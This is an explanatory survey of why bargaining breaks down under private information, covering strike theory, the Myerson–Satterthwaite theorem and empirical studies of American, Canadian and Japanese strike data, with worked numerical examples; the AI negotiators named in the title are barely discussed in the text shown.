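# Private information and bargaining breakdown: evidence from strikes, lawsuits and laboratories, and what it implies for AI negotiators

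## Why bargainers with a deal available still break off

Bargaining breaks down when the parties walk away with nothing although some deal would have left both better off, or when they reach a deal only after a strike or trial that both had to pay for. Economists, legal scholars and political scientists have studied such failures in wage talks, lawsuits and wars. Since the 1980s, the leading explanation in economics has been private information, meaning that one side knows something relevant to the bargain that the other does not. Nearly all the evidence concerns human bargainers. AI systems that make and accept offers for a person or company now face similar situations, and whether they break off talks for the same reasons is a newer question.

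A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no deal. If a seller would accept 5,000 or more for a car and a buyer would pay up to 7,000, any price in between suits both. The surplus, which economists often call the pie, is the parties' combined gain from a deal, here 2,000. Under complete information, both sides know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other does too. With private information, the buyer might know only that the seller's limit is between 4,000 and 8,000, and then neither can be sure that a pie exists.

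### The Hicks paradox

During a strike, workers lose wages and the firm loses output, and in the end the two sides sign a contract. If both could foresee that contract, they could sign it on the first day and avoid those losses. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Why are there strikes?* quotes the economist John Kennan on the problem this creates for economists. If a theory could predict when a strike would happen and how it would end, the parties could use it to avoid the strike, so a successful theory of strikes would seem to predict that there are none.

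Economists call this puzzle the Hicks paradox, after the British economist John Hicks. According to *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020), Hicks attributed most strikes to "faulty negotiation". According to Kennan, he also said competent negotiators might strike because the union wants to keep a reputation for toughness or because at least one side has private information. These reasons overlap, since a union can only build a reputation for toughness with an employer who is unsure how tough it is.

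Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson offered a different answer to the paradox in 1969. In their model, union members expect more than the firm will pay. The leaders know this but allow a strike because they would lose their standing if they signed a poor contract. Lost pay then lowers the members' expectations until the leaders can safely sign. Chun and colleagues object that this avoids the paradox, since only the firm in the model chooses its best course while the union follows a fixed rule.

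The paradox extends beyond wage disputes. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) ask why legal battles run long and why workers' grievances end in costly arbitration, when the parties could have settled earlier on the same terms. They answer that the parties must first learn about each other, and that each has reason to mislead the other while they do.

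Talk alone does not solve this problem, because a firm with plenty of money also wants the union to believe it is short of money. *Determinants of US Labor Disputes* cites a front-page *New York Times* story from October 1990 about wage talks between New York City and its municipal workers. The talks had stalled because union leaders increasingly distrusted the city's claims of financial distress. One of them recalled that the city had forecast a deficit every year under Mayor Koch.

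### A strike in numbers

An invented example shows how two careful bargainers can end up in a strike. The most a firm can pay is either 10 or 6. The firm knows which, but the union knows only that there is a 60 percent chance it is 10. The union makes one demand, which becomes the wage if the firm accepts. If the firm refuses, there is a strike, which costs each side 1, reveals the most the firm can pay, and ends with the wage at half that amount.

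The firm's choice comes first. A firm that can pay 10 would come out of a strike paying 5 and having lost 1, which leaves it with 4. Accepting a demand of 6 also leaves it with 4, so 6 is the most it will accept. A firm that can pay 6 would come out of a strike with 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, so it accepts nothing above 4. (A firm that is indifferent accepts.)

The union therefore has two demands worth considering:

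- It can demand 4. Both kinds of firm accept, and the union gets 4 for certain.
- It can demand 6. The rich firm accepts. The poor firm refuses, and the union comes out of the strike with 3 − 1 = 2. On average the union gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4.

The union does better with 6, so it strikes 40 percent of the time. Economists call it screening when a bargainer makes a demand that only some types of opponent will accept, so that a refusal reveals the opponent's type. If the union knew which firm it faced, it would demand 6 from the rich firm and 4 from the poor one. Both would accept, there would be no strikes, and the union would average 5.2. The firm averages 3.2 either way, so the union bears the whole expected cost of the strikes, 0.8.

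Chun and colleagues raise an objection to the whole family of models, which is that a poor firm could simply open its books. Once the poorest firms prove their poverty, the union can read a refusal to do so as a sign of wealth. The next poorest firms then have reason to disclose too, and so on until the information is no longer private. They also give a partial answer, which is that accounts establish accounting profit but leave room for doubt about economic profit, the figure that matters for what a firm can afford. In the example, the poor firm also has no reason to bear even a small cost of disclosure, because it ends up with 2 whether it goes through a strike or proves its poverty and pays 4.

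The table shows what happens as the union's uncertainty shrinks. It varies the high value and the cost of a strike, and keeps the odds at 60 to 40.

| Firm can pay | Strike cost to each side | Union's average from the high demand | Union's certain wage from the safe demand | Strike rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 6 | 1 | 4.4 | 4 | 40% |
| 9 or 6 | 1 | 4.1 | 4 | 40% |
| 8 or 6 | 1 | 3.8 | 4 | 0% |
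| 10 or 6 | 2 | 4.6 | 5 | 0% |
| 8 or 6 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 40% |

Lowering the high value from 10 to 9 reduces the union's uncertainty about the firm's value but leaves the strike rate unchanged. Lowering it again to 8 eliminates strikes. When the union asks for more than the safe wage, it gains half the difference between the two values if the firm is rich and loses both sides' combined strike costs if the firm is poor. With values of 10 and 6, it has a 60 percent chance of gaining 2 and a 40 percent chance of losing 2, so the gamble is worth taking. It stops being worthwhile when the high value falls below about 8.67. Reducing uncertainty can therefore have no effect on strikes until it crosses a threshold, so a researcher would find no effect when comparing firms at 10 and 9 but would see strikes disappear when comparing firms at 9 and 8.

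The last two rows vary the cost. At 2 each, strikes vanish although the union knows no more than before. At 0.5 each, they return even though the firm's values lie only 2 apart. Compare the first row with the last: the range of the firm's values has halved, the cost of a strike has halved too, and the strike rate has not moved. Cheap breakdown can undo the effect of better information. (Each strike does less damage, since the two sides now lose 1 between them instead of 2.)

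Even in this example, breakdown can become less likely as uncertainty grows. If the values stay at 10 and 6 and the cost at 1, but the union puts the chance of a rich firm at 45 percent, it is slightly less sure which firm it faces. It now makes the safe demand, because the risky demand has a lower expected payoff.

In the example, the strike rate depends only on the sum of the two sides' costs, and moving cost from one side to the other changes only the wage. Chun and colleagues describe an older "joint-cost" theory with a similar result but a different mechanism. It holds that unions and firms write procedures in advance for the disputes that would cost them most, so expensive strikes become rare. Pantsios and Polachek (2017), however, found that higher strike costs have an ambiguous effect. In their model, a union with higher costs holds out less often and concedes more, which makes conceding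 less profitable for the firm, so the firm holds out more.

One feature of the example survives almost any change in the rules: breakdown strikes the small pies. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, proved this for a game in which one player knows the size of the pie, the other does not, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Let a small pie π₁ lead to a deal with probability γ₁ and give the uninformed player x₁ on average. Let γ₂ and x₂ be the same quantities for a larger pie π₂. In equilibrium the informed player cannot gain by behaving as if the pie had the other size, so

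γ₁π₁ − x₁ ≥ γ₂π₁ − x₂ and γ₂π₂ − x₂ ≥ γ₁π₂ − x₁.

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (γ₂ − γ₁)(π₂ − π₁) ≥ 0, so the larger pie must lead to a deal at least as often as the smaller one. By the same reasoning, the uninformed player receives the same amount from every pie size at which a deal is certain. A union that never risks a breakdown must therefore accept the same wage from rich and poor firms.

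### Screening, signalling and attrition

*Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares screening, signalling and attrition models, three families in which strikes arise between rational parties. The models differ in who acts on the private information and how.

The example above is a screening model with only one demand. In the full version, the uninformed side makes a series of demands, each lower than the one before. A highly profitable firm loses most from a stoppage and accepts early. A less profitable firm holds out for a better offer, and each refusal lowers the union's estimate of what the firm can pay. But if the union can cut its demand a moment after a refusal, even a highly profitable firm will wait for the cut, so the union has to start low. Chun and colleagues describe how, as the interval between offers gets shorter, strikes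 shrink to nothing and the firm ends up with all the gains. Economists call this the Coase property. Screening therefore requires a union that can commit to waiting between demands, which the example assumes by allowing only one.

In signalling models the informed side chooses how long the dispute lasts, and bears the cost in order to show that its position is as weak as it claims. Cramton and Tracy (2003), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, set out such a model of wage talks. The union opens with a wage demand. Firms whose value from the workforce lies above some cutoff *m* accept at once. A firm with a lower value *v* lets part of the contract period pass and then offers a lower wage, which the union accepts. The part it lets pass, discounted for time, is

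(m − v) / (m + c),

where *c* depends on what the firm pays out and the workers take in during the dispute. If the workers stay on the job under the expired contract, which labour economists call a holdout, *c* is zero. A firm whose value is 80 percent of the cutoff then waits out a fifth of the contract, and a firm at half the cutoff waits out half. A richer firm could copy the wait and get the lower wage, but the lost output would cost it more than the wage saved.

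Cramton and Tracy proved that disputes become both more frequent and longer as the firm's possible values spread out. But the share of negotiations that run into a dispute, counting holdouts as well as strikes, never falls below one-half, which it approaches as the uncertainty disappears. When all the firm's possible values lie close together, *m* and *v* nearly coincide and the dispute ends almost as soon as it begins. A union in this model can always ask for a little more than the poorest firm would pay, because the resulting dispute may be as short as the parties like. In the numerical example, the strike had a fixed cost, so a small enough gap ended strikes completely. Better information may therefore reduce the number of breakdowns or only their length, depending on whether a breakdown has a minimum cost.

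When both sides have private information, each can signal it by delaying. In Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992), a buyer and a seller each wait before making an offer. A party that expects to gain a lot from the trade is more impatient and concedes earlier. They trade whenever a gain exists, but late. Chun and colleagues report Kennan and Wilson's later calculation that simple signalling models produce strikes as long as real ones only if the union discounts the future at an implausibly high rate. They think that including the option of a holdout largely corrects this mismatch.

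In attrition models, neither side knows what delay costs the other. Whoever lasts longer wins the whole prize, and a party with low costs holds out because it expects to outlast an opponent whose costs are probably higher. Biologists devised this "war of attrition" to study contests between animals. It captures the endurance contest in a strike, and it fits the common finding that the longer a strike has lasted, the less likely it is to settle soon. The winner-takes-all prize suits disputes over union recognition, which an employer either grants or refuses, better than disputes over a wage rise, which the two sides can split. Late nineteenth-century American strikes over recognition had something of this character. The main theoretical problem is that the model has infinitely many equilibria, which differ in when each side would give in, and it gives no obvious reason to expect any one of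 them.

### When no procedure can save every deal

All these models fix some rules of bargaining, and one might hope that a cleverer procedure, with a mediator perhaps, would get rid of the losses. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions none can. Their setting is a seller with one indivisible object and a possible buyer. The conditions are these:

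- Each knows what the object is worth to them and not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent of each other, and each may fall anywhere within a known range.
- The ranges overlap, so that nobody can be certain beforehand whether a worthwhile trade exists.
- Trade is voluntary. Neither party, whatever their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts money in.
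- Both are risk neutral: they care about average gains and not about the spread around them.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The revelation principle makes it possible to prove this for every procedure at once. Any equilibrium of any bargaining game can be reproduced by a broker who asks both parties for their true values and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither party gains by lying to the broker, because neither would gain by deviating in the original game. It is therefore enough to show that no broker to whom both parties would report truthfully can arrange trade in exactly those cases.

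Ausubel and colleagues give a proof that makes the obstacle easy to see. One way to make honesty the best strategy for both parties, and still complete every worthwhile trade, is to give each of them the entire gain from the trade. The scheme then has to pay out twice what the trade creates. Any other efficient scheme leaves the parties with the same average payoffs, apart from a fixed fee. A fee large enough to cover the shortfall would drive off the buyers with the lowest values and the sellers with the highest, who expect little from taking part. Only a subsidy could cover it, and the conditions exclude subsidies.

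Suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The subsidy would then have to be at least 1/6, which is as much as the trade is worth on average to the two together. Without it, the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The two can achieve this with a simple game in which both name a price at the same moment and, if the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between. In the best equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A seller with value 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with value 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a deal was worth 0.2 to them together.

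Ausubel and colleagues put the loss in this best case at 16 percent of the possible gains, but about 44 percent of worthwhile trades fail. A worthwhile trade exists in half of all cases, and in 7/32 of all cases it exists but falls through. The trades that fail are the ones with small gains, so the breakdown rate can give a very different impression of the same bargaining than the share of gains lost.

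Each condition of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that efficient trade can be possible when values don't span continuous ranges. Suppose the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with even odds. The rule "trade at 2 if both are willing" then achieves every worthwhile trade. Ausubel and colleagues list other exceptions. If the two values are correlated, efficient trade may be possible. If the parties know each other's values and are unsure only about what delay costs the other, they can trade at a price between the values. Competition also reduces the loss, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/*m*² in a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption of risk neutrality and find that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough. McAfee (2007), in *The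 Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information need not destroy more than half of the possible gains.

The theorem does not apply to the union in the numerical example, because both sides know that a deal is worth having and the firm would always accept a wage of 4. The union risks a strike only because it wants a larger share than that safe demand would bring. Private information can therefore lead to breakdown either by making it unavoidable or by making the risk of it worth taking, and the two cases call for different remedies.

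Private information about quality can do even more harm. Suppose a used car is worth *s* to the seller and 1.5 × *s* to the buyer, where *s* is the car's quality, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. At a price of 0.6, only sellers with a quality below 0.6 accept. Their cars average 0.3 in quality and are worth 0.45 to the buyer, who would lose by paying 0.6. The same happens at every other price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no bargaining procedure produces any trade unless the buyer values the car at least twice as much as the seller does. Two sides can therefore fail to trade even when both know that a good deal exists, if one of them has private information about something both care about.

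### Three things called uncertainty

Writers on bargaining use "uncertainty" for three things that have different consequences. So far it has meant private information, as when the firm knows its profits and the union does not. It can also mean a risk that both sides assess alike, or a disagreement between two forecasts when neither side has private information.

Shared risk alone does not prevent a deal in these models. Suppose a strike would end with a wage of either 7 or 3, and both sides think the two are equally likely. Each expects 5 on average. If a strike costs each side 1, the union would accept any wage of 4 or more to avoid it and the firm would pay up to 6, which leaves ample room for a deal. If the parties dislike risk, the room grows. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, under very broad conditions, states also have a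 settlement available that both would prefer to a risky and costly fight. He thought only two mechanisms could explain war between rational states, and one of them was private information about strength or resolve, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it.

There are minor exceptions. Chun and colleagues cite a model in which people who like gambles prefer the uncertain outcome of a strike to a certain settlement. Parties may also delay agreement because the amount to be divided might grow, but waiting for that is sensible and doesn't count as a breakdown.

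Bargaining is more likely to break down when the two sides forecast different outcomes. Suppose the union expects a strike to end in a wage of 7, the firm expects 4, and the strike would again cost each side 1. The union will not accept less than 6 and the firm will not pay more than 5, so no wage satisfies both, even though neither is hiding anything. The same comparison, applied to judgments and legal costs, gives the standard formula for which lawsuits go to trial. Disclosing the firm's accounts would not help, because both sides may have already read them and drawn different conclusions.

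Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, showed that optimism does not always delay agreement. His players divide a dollar, and whoever makes the offers has the advantage. Suppose only one more round remains, a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today, and each player puts their own chance of making the last offer at 60 percent. Each then expects 54 cents from waiting. Together they expect $1.08, so no division of the dollar today can satisfy both. But with many rounds ahead, if both know that the optimism will persist, they agree at once because neither can hope for generous terms from the other soon.

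Delay returns when the players expect to learn. Each expects events to prove its forecast right and persuade the other, so both think it worth waiting. They settle once learning has slowed, well before their forecasts agree. On this account, optimists with firmer initial beliefs settle sooner.

Private information and differing forecasts can each cause a strike, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which one did. Chun and colleagues make this point about strike data, where a union that has misjudged the firm's position can look the same as one that is deliberately screening the firm. The remedies differ, because disclosure works on private information, whereas differing forecasts converge only if something changes them, such as an opinion both sides trust or later events.

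## Whether strikes follow uncertainty about the firm's profits

If strikes happen because a union has to find out what the firm can pay, they should be more frequent and longer where the union knows less about the firm's profits. This is hard to test because nobody records what a union knows. Researchers instead use a measurable proxy for the union's uncertainty, so their results depend on how closely the proxy tracks it.

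The economist Joseph Tracy (1986), in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, started from a screening model with a series of falling demands. The union knows only that the most the firm can pay lies somewhere between *l* and *h*, with every amount equally likely. Workers who never reach a deal can earn *R* elsewhere. The firm accepts the first demand, and so avoids a strike, if the most it can pay is above the cutoff

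R + k(h − R),

where *k* is a fraction that depends on the number of demands the union can make and on what delay costs each side. The probability of a strike is the share of the range from *l* to *h* that lies below the cutoff.

Suppose, for illustration, that the union can make two demands and a strike halves the value of any deal to both sides, so *k* is 0.6.

| Case | Firm can pay | Workers can earn elsewhere | Cutoff | Strike probability |
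|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 to 13 | 4 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Less uncertainty | 6 to 12 | 4 | 8.8 | 47% |
| Richer firm, same uncertainty | 6 to 14 | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Better jobs elsewhere | 5 to 13 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 58% |

In the first row, the union opens by asking for 8.05. Firms that can pay 9.4 or more accept, and the rest go through a strike, after which the union asks for 6.7. Firms that cannot pay 6.7 never reach a deal. The other rows show Tracy's three predictions: strikes become rarer when the union knows more or when there is more to share, and more common when the workers have better alternatives. He derived the same predictions for unconditional duration, the average length of strikes when negotiations without a strike count as zero days.

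Tracy tested only the direction of these effects, and his model would overpredict how often strikes occur. His formula applies only if the least profitable firms would still refuse the union's last demand. With two or more rounds of demands, that condition implies a strike in more than a third of negotiations, but only 15 percent of those he studied led to one.

### Share prices and strikes, 1973–1977

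Tracy studied 1,319 contract negotiations reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They took place in American manufacturing between 1973 and 1977, and each covered at least 1,000 workers. Of these, 198 led to strikes, which lasted 50 days on average.

He used the variability of the firm's share returns as a proxy for the union's uncertainty, reasoning that if investors find a company's future hard to judge, the union probably does too. He measured this variability over 250 trading days ending six months before the old contract expired, so that speculation about the coming negotiations would not affect it.

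He then split the variability into two parts. One reflects how strongly the firm's share price responds to movements of the whole market. The other, which remains after subtracting those movements, captures news about the firm itself. A firm has no obvious advantage over its union in forecasting the national economy, so a union would gain little by striking to learn the firm's forecast. But managers may well know more than the union about the firm's orders and costs. If private information causes strikes, the firm-specific part should matter more than the market part.

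The table shows what Tracy estimated for an increase of one standard deviation in each measure.

| Variability in share returns | Chance of a strike | Length of a strike | Strike days per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +3.0 points | +8.1 days | +2.5 days |
| Firm-specific part | +2.5 points | +8.1 days | +2.3 days |
| Market-wide part | +1.2 points | no change | +0.6 days |

The effects of total variability are statistically significant, as are the firm-specific effects on the chance of a strike and on strike days per negotiation. None of the market-wide effects are significant. A rise of 2.5 percentage points is modest but not trivial when the average strike rate is 15 percent.

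The contrast between the two parts is the study's most distinctive evidence for private information, but it is weaker than it looks. The two effects on the probability of a strike differ by 1.3 points, and the reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.9 points on each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When Tracy compared firms only with others in the same industry, the gap narrowed. The firm-specific effect fell to 1.8 points and was only marginally significant, while the market-wide effect was 1.4 points.

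### What variable share prices may measure instead

A company's share price may be volatile because its business is risky, and its managers may be as surprised by events as the union is. Tracy acknowledged that his test relies on the firm knowing some of the news before the market does. If it doesn't, the link between volatile share prices and strikes needs another explanation, because uncertainty that both sides share should not by itself cause strikes.

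Industry-wide shocks might explain the link between uncertainty and strikes. Subtracting the whole market's movements from a firm's stock returns doesn't remove news that affects, say, all steel producers at once. Tracy's comparison within industries removes lasting differences between steel and food processing, but not a shock that hits steel in a particular year. Such a shock might provoke strikes by changing what is at stake, such as jobs or work rules, even if the union knew all about it.

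Weak finances could also explain a link between volatile stock and strikes. Heavy debt makes a company's stock more volatile, and a financially weak company has less to share with its workers. In Tracy's model, having less to share would by itself make a strike more likely.

His measure also cannot separate private information from differing forecasts, because a company whose future is hard to judge leaves room for both.

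### The predictions that did less well

Tracy also predicted that a larger surplus would make strikes rarer. Part of the surplus comes from workers' skills that are worth more at their current firm than elsewhere, and he used the average work experience of union members in each industry as a rough measure of those skills. One standard deviation more experience was associated with a strike rate 8 points lower, by far the largest effect in the study.

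When Tracy calculated the same measure from a 1979 survey, its effect was small and statistically insignificant. Average time in the present job, which is closer to what the theory requires, had a larger effect that was also insignificant. He suspected measurement error, with reason, since the survey's job tenure data included only one union member from the tobacco industry and three from lumber. But experience varies only between industries in his data, so the original result could reflect any other difference between them.

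Monopoly profits are another source of surplus. Contrary to the prediction, strikes were more common where the four largest firms had a greater share of their industry's sales. The difference was 1.7 points across the sample and 2.2 points within industries, and both estimates were borderline significant.

The evidence on economic conditions was mixed. When employment in an industry was 5 percent above its usual path, the chance of a strike was about 2 percentage points lower, which fits the idea that a strike sacrifices more during a boom. When employment in the surrounding state was 4 percent above its usual path, the chance was 5 points higher, which also fits, because strikers can then find temporary work more easily. But those strikes were two weeks shorter, so strike days per negotiation hardly changed. In Tracy's model, both the chance of a strike and strike days per negotiation should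 have risen.

### Later American data, and Japan

In *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes*, Cramton and Tracy (1994) applied the firm-specific measure to 1,212 negotiations between 1970 and 1989. They looked at strikes and at all disputes, including holdouts. The table shows the change in each for a one-standard-deviation increase in the share-price measure.

| Period | Any dispute | Strike |
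|---|---|---|
| 1970–1981 | +4.0 points | +1.4 points |
| 1982–1989 | −2.9 points | −0.1 points |
| Whole period | +1.5 points | +1.3 points |

The effect on all disputes is statistically significant only before 1982. The effect on strikes alone is not significant in any period, even though the earlier years include the years in which Tracy found an effect. The effect on disputes fell by about 7 points between the two periods, a statistically significant drop, so the relationship seems to have changed.

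Cramton and Tracy suggest that strikes may have become a weaker threat because employers grew more willing to replace strikers permanently after the air-traffic controllers' union was defeated in 1981. That could well explain why unions chose holdouts over strikes, but it explains less well why disputes of both kinds were no longer linked to uncertainty about profits. The share-price measure may also have become less reliable in the 1980s, when takeover rumours could move a company's shares even if they had little to do with what it could afford to pay.

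Some researchers studied uncertainty about inflation. Cramton and Tracy cite Gramm, Hendricks and Kahn, who found more strikes when professional forecasts of inflation were further apart. Cramton and Tracy built their own measure of uncertainty from past price movements and found no link with strikes. Neither result tests private information directly, since a firm knows no more about next year's prices than a union does. Disagreement among forecasters fits the differing-forecasts explanation better. But forecasters may also disagree more when inflation is high, and high inflation erodes the old wage, which gives workers a grievance whether or not anyone is uncertain.

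The Japanese evidence contradicts the early American results. In their survey, Cramton and Tracy report that Ohtake and Tracy studied bargaining in Japanese industries from 1970 to 1990. Disputes were more common when uncertainty about the whole economy was high, and less common when uncertainty about the particular industry was high. If private information drives disputes, the pattern should be the reverse. But industry averages are a poor guide to what one union knows about one employer, because unions and firms both hear news that affects the whole industry.

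### Learning from other bargains

All these tests treat each negotiation in isolation, although unions and firms bargain again every few years and a union can also watch what happens at other companies. Kennan, in the abstract of a research project on bargaining models, called this approach a serious limitation of the literature and thought it remained to be seen whether the theory had much empirical substance.

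In pattern bargaining, a union settles with one firm first and then asks its competitors for similar terms. If the firms have similar private information, the union also learns something about the others from a dispute at the first. Cramton and Tracy reasoned that pattern bargaining should therefore reduce disputes overall. They expected to find more pattern bargaining in industries where a few unions represent most of the unionised workers.

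Their results support this only in part. Over the whole period, disputes were no less common in such industries, but strikes were. A one-standard-deviation increase in union concentration was associated with a strike rate 2.4 percentage points lower over the whole period and 4.8 points lower before 1982. Only the pre-1982 figure is clearly significant. A dominant union may also differ in other ways, such as having more experienced negotiators, so the difference may not come from learning.

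A more direct test would compare unions that see the firm's accounts with unions that don't. But firms usually choose whether to share their accounts, so those that do might have fewer strikes because they get along with the union or because there was little to fight over. A law that required only some firms to disclose their accounts would give better evidence.

### How often strikes happen, how long they last and how they end

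A model can correctly predict the effect of uncertainty and still describe strikes badly. Kennan and Wilson therefore compared the screening, signalling and attrition models with studies of Canadian and American strikes. They looked at how often strikes occur, how long they last on average, the wage at which they end, and the settlement rate, which is the share of continuing strikes that end in a given week.

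Screening and signalling models tend to predict conflict too often. Tracy's formula implies strikes in more than a third of negotiations, and Cramton and Tracy's signalling model implies disputes in at least half. Cramton and Tracy counted strikes in 10 percent of the 5,002 American negotiations for which they had records. Their model comes close to the observed dispute rate only because it also covers holdouts, which bring the share of negotiations with a dispute to 57 percent.

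The settlement rate is a sharper test because the models differ on how it should change during a strike. In the signalling model, poorer firms wait longer to settle. If firms' values are spread evenly, about the same number settle each week while the number still in dispute shrinks, so the settlement rate rises. Cramton and Tracy fitted this model to American data, with values spread evenly within 7 percent of the average and contracts lasting 2.7 years. In the fitted model, the settlement rate starts at 11 percent a week. By their formula, it doubles after about a month, and the last dispute ends after about nine weeks.

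In Tracy's sample of real strikes, the average length was 50 days with a standard deviation of 65, so some lasted far longer than nine weeks. After allowing for differences between firms and local conditions, he found that the settlement rate stayed practically constant throughout a strike. This fits neither the rising rate in the signalling example nor the falling rate that researchers often cite as evidence for attrition models.

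The settlement rate can also fall because the data mix different kinds of strike. Suppose half of all strikes have a 20 percent chance of settling each week and the other half have a 5 percent chance. In the first week, 12.5 percent settle. After eight weeks, most strikes in the first group are over and the overall rate is down to about 8 percent, although no individual strike has become harder to settle. Similarly, the signalling model could produce very long strikes if some unions were much more uncertain than others. Cramton and Tracy use such differences to explain why average durations are well above the median. The settlement rate is therefore weaker evidence for or against any of the models than it first appears.

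Business cycles pose another problem for the usual models, which predict that the frequency and length of strikes rise or fall together when a strike is the union's only weapon. Most of the Canadian and American evidence in Cramton and Tracy's survey shows shorter strikes in good times, and some of it shows more frequent ones. Vroman found both in American manufacturing between 1957 and 1984. But a study of 6,000 British negotiations in the 1980s found more strikes where regional labour markets were slack.

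Attrition models best fit strikes from over a century ago. Card and Olson (1995) studied American strikes of the 1880s, in which workers either won a definite rise or went back at the old wage. They interpreted these strikes as contests of endurance and estimated when each side would have given in. Huberman and Young (1995), in *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14*, compared three explanations of how long strikes lasted. The screening model did poorly when the strike was about something other than wages. This would be expected if screening works through wages, because a union can learn how much a firm can pay from the firm's refusal of a wage demand, but may learn little about profits from a refusal over recognition or work rules. For strikes over several issues at once, a model of strike waves with elements of attrition fit best.

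### The joint-cost theory

The main rival explanation is the joint-cost theory, which Kennan and the economists Reder and Neumann put forward in 1980. It predicts that strikes are rarer and shorter when their combined cost to both sides is higher, whatever each side knows about the other.

Much of Tracy's evidence fits both theories. When an industry is booming, the surplus is larger and both sides lose more in a strike, so both theories predict fewer strikes. When local employment is high, strikers can more easily find temporary jobs and lose less income, so both theories predict more strikes. His share-price result could help distinguish the theories, because uncertainty plays no role in the joint-cost theory. But it counts against that theory only if strikes are not also cheaper where share prices are volatile.

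Cramton and Tracy object that the joint-cost theory includes what a dispute costs the parties but not what they gain from it. In their signalling model, a dispute that destroys more output per day is also a stronger threat, so it widens the gap between the wages that rich and poor firms end up paying. Each day of waiting then costs a firm more but also saves it more on wages. In a holdout the two effects cancel, so the frequency and length of disputes don't depend on how costly they are.

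That result applies to costs that build up day by day, not to those that arise as soon as a dispute starts, such as the loss of customers' goodwill. Cramton and Tracy calculate that a fixed cost of this kind, equal to about 1 percent of the expected pie, would halve the predicted dispute rate. We therefore can't tell the theories apart by finding that expensive strikes are rare, because private information and a small fixed cost would produce the same pattern.

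To separate the two theories, researchers need cases where uncertainty changes but costs do not, or where the theories predict opposite effects from a change in costs. Evidence on financial support for strikers does not separate them, because both predict more strikes when someone else bears part of the workers' loss. Cramton and Tracy's survey cites American evidence that strikes are more frequent among unions with more liquid assets per member, and in states where strikers can draw unemployment benefit if the firm keeps operating. The link with union assets may also arise because unions that expect to strike save more.

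Bans on replacement workers provide a better test, because the two theories predict opposite effects. A firm that cannot replace its strikers loses more output, so the joint-cost theory predicts fewer and shorter strikes. Cramton and Tracy's model predicts more and longer ones, partly because a ban makes striking more attractive to the union than staying at work. Quebec banned replacements in 1978, and British Columbia and Ontario followed in 1993. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy examined Canadian contracts from 1967 to 1993 and estimated that bans made strikes 12 percentage points more common and 24 days longer. The estimate for frequency is imprecise, and the estimate for length is only marginally significant. Among the other studies in the survey, one found that strikes in Quebec were about 7 days longer after the ban, and two found no significant effect on how often strikes occurred. These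 results are some evidence against the joint-cost theory, but three provinces are too few for a firm conclusion.

Wage controls limit what a union can demand without obviously changing what a strike costs. In a model with private information, fewer firms refuse a lower opening demand, so controls should reduce strikes. The survey reports that the first stage of President Nixon's controls in the 1970s reduced American strike rates by nearly 5 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 13.8 percent. In Canada, Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy estimated that controls reduced strike rates by 5.7 percentage points and made strikes 24 percent shorter. The joint-cost theory does not readily explain such a drop, but the differing-forecasts account does, because a legal ceiling on wages also brings the two sides' expectations of the outcome closer together.

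## Wages after long strikes, and disputes without a strike

If strikes reveal what a firm can pay, then among firms that look alike to the union, those with longer strikes should settle at lower wages. Economists call this relation between strike length and wages the concession curve. It slopes downward in both the screening and the signalling models because less profitable firms lose less by waiting.

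Ashenfelter and Johnson's model of union politics also predicts lower wage settlements after longer strikes, because union members gradually lower their expectations as they lose pay. Finding this pattern therefore cannot prove that private information causes strikes. If wages did not fall with strike length, that would be a problem for both theories.

The slope may be hard to detect even if the theory is right. In the signalling model that Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, developed, the wage equals what workers receive during the strike plus half of what the strike destroys. When Cramton and Tracy fitted the model to American data, they assumed that a strike destroys a quarter of the workforce's value to the firm. If the average value is 1 and strikers can earn 0.35 elsewhere, a firm with value *v* settles at

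0.35 + ½ × 0.25 × v.

Firms' values range from 0.93 to 1.07, and firms above about 1.00 accept the union's opening demand. The remaining firms settle at wages between 0.466 and 0.475. The poorest firm waits about nine weeks and pays only 2 percent less than a firm that settles almost at once.

### Card's and McConnell's tests

Sheena McConnell (1989) and David Card (1990) used individual contracts to estimate how the agreed wage varied with the length of the preceding strike. McConnell found that wages in American contracts fell by about 3 percent per 100 days of strike. Card found no compelling evidence of a decline in contracts from Canadian manufacturing. In his data, wages rose slightly with length among short strikes and fell slightly among long ones, which gives the signalling model little support.

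The fitted model also has a slope of 3 percent per 100 days, but this does not independently confirm McConnell's estimate, because Cramton and Tracy chose the figure for strikers' outside earnings to make the model reproduce that estimate.

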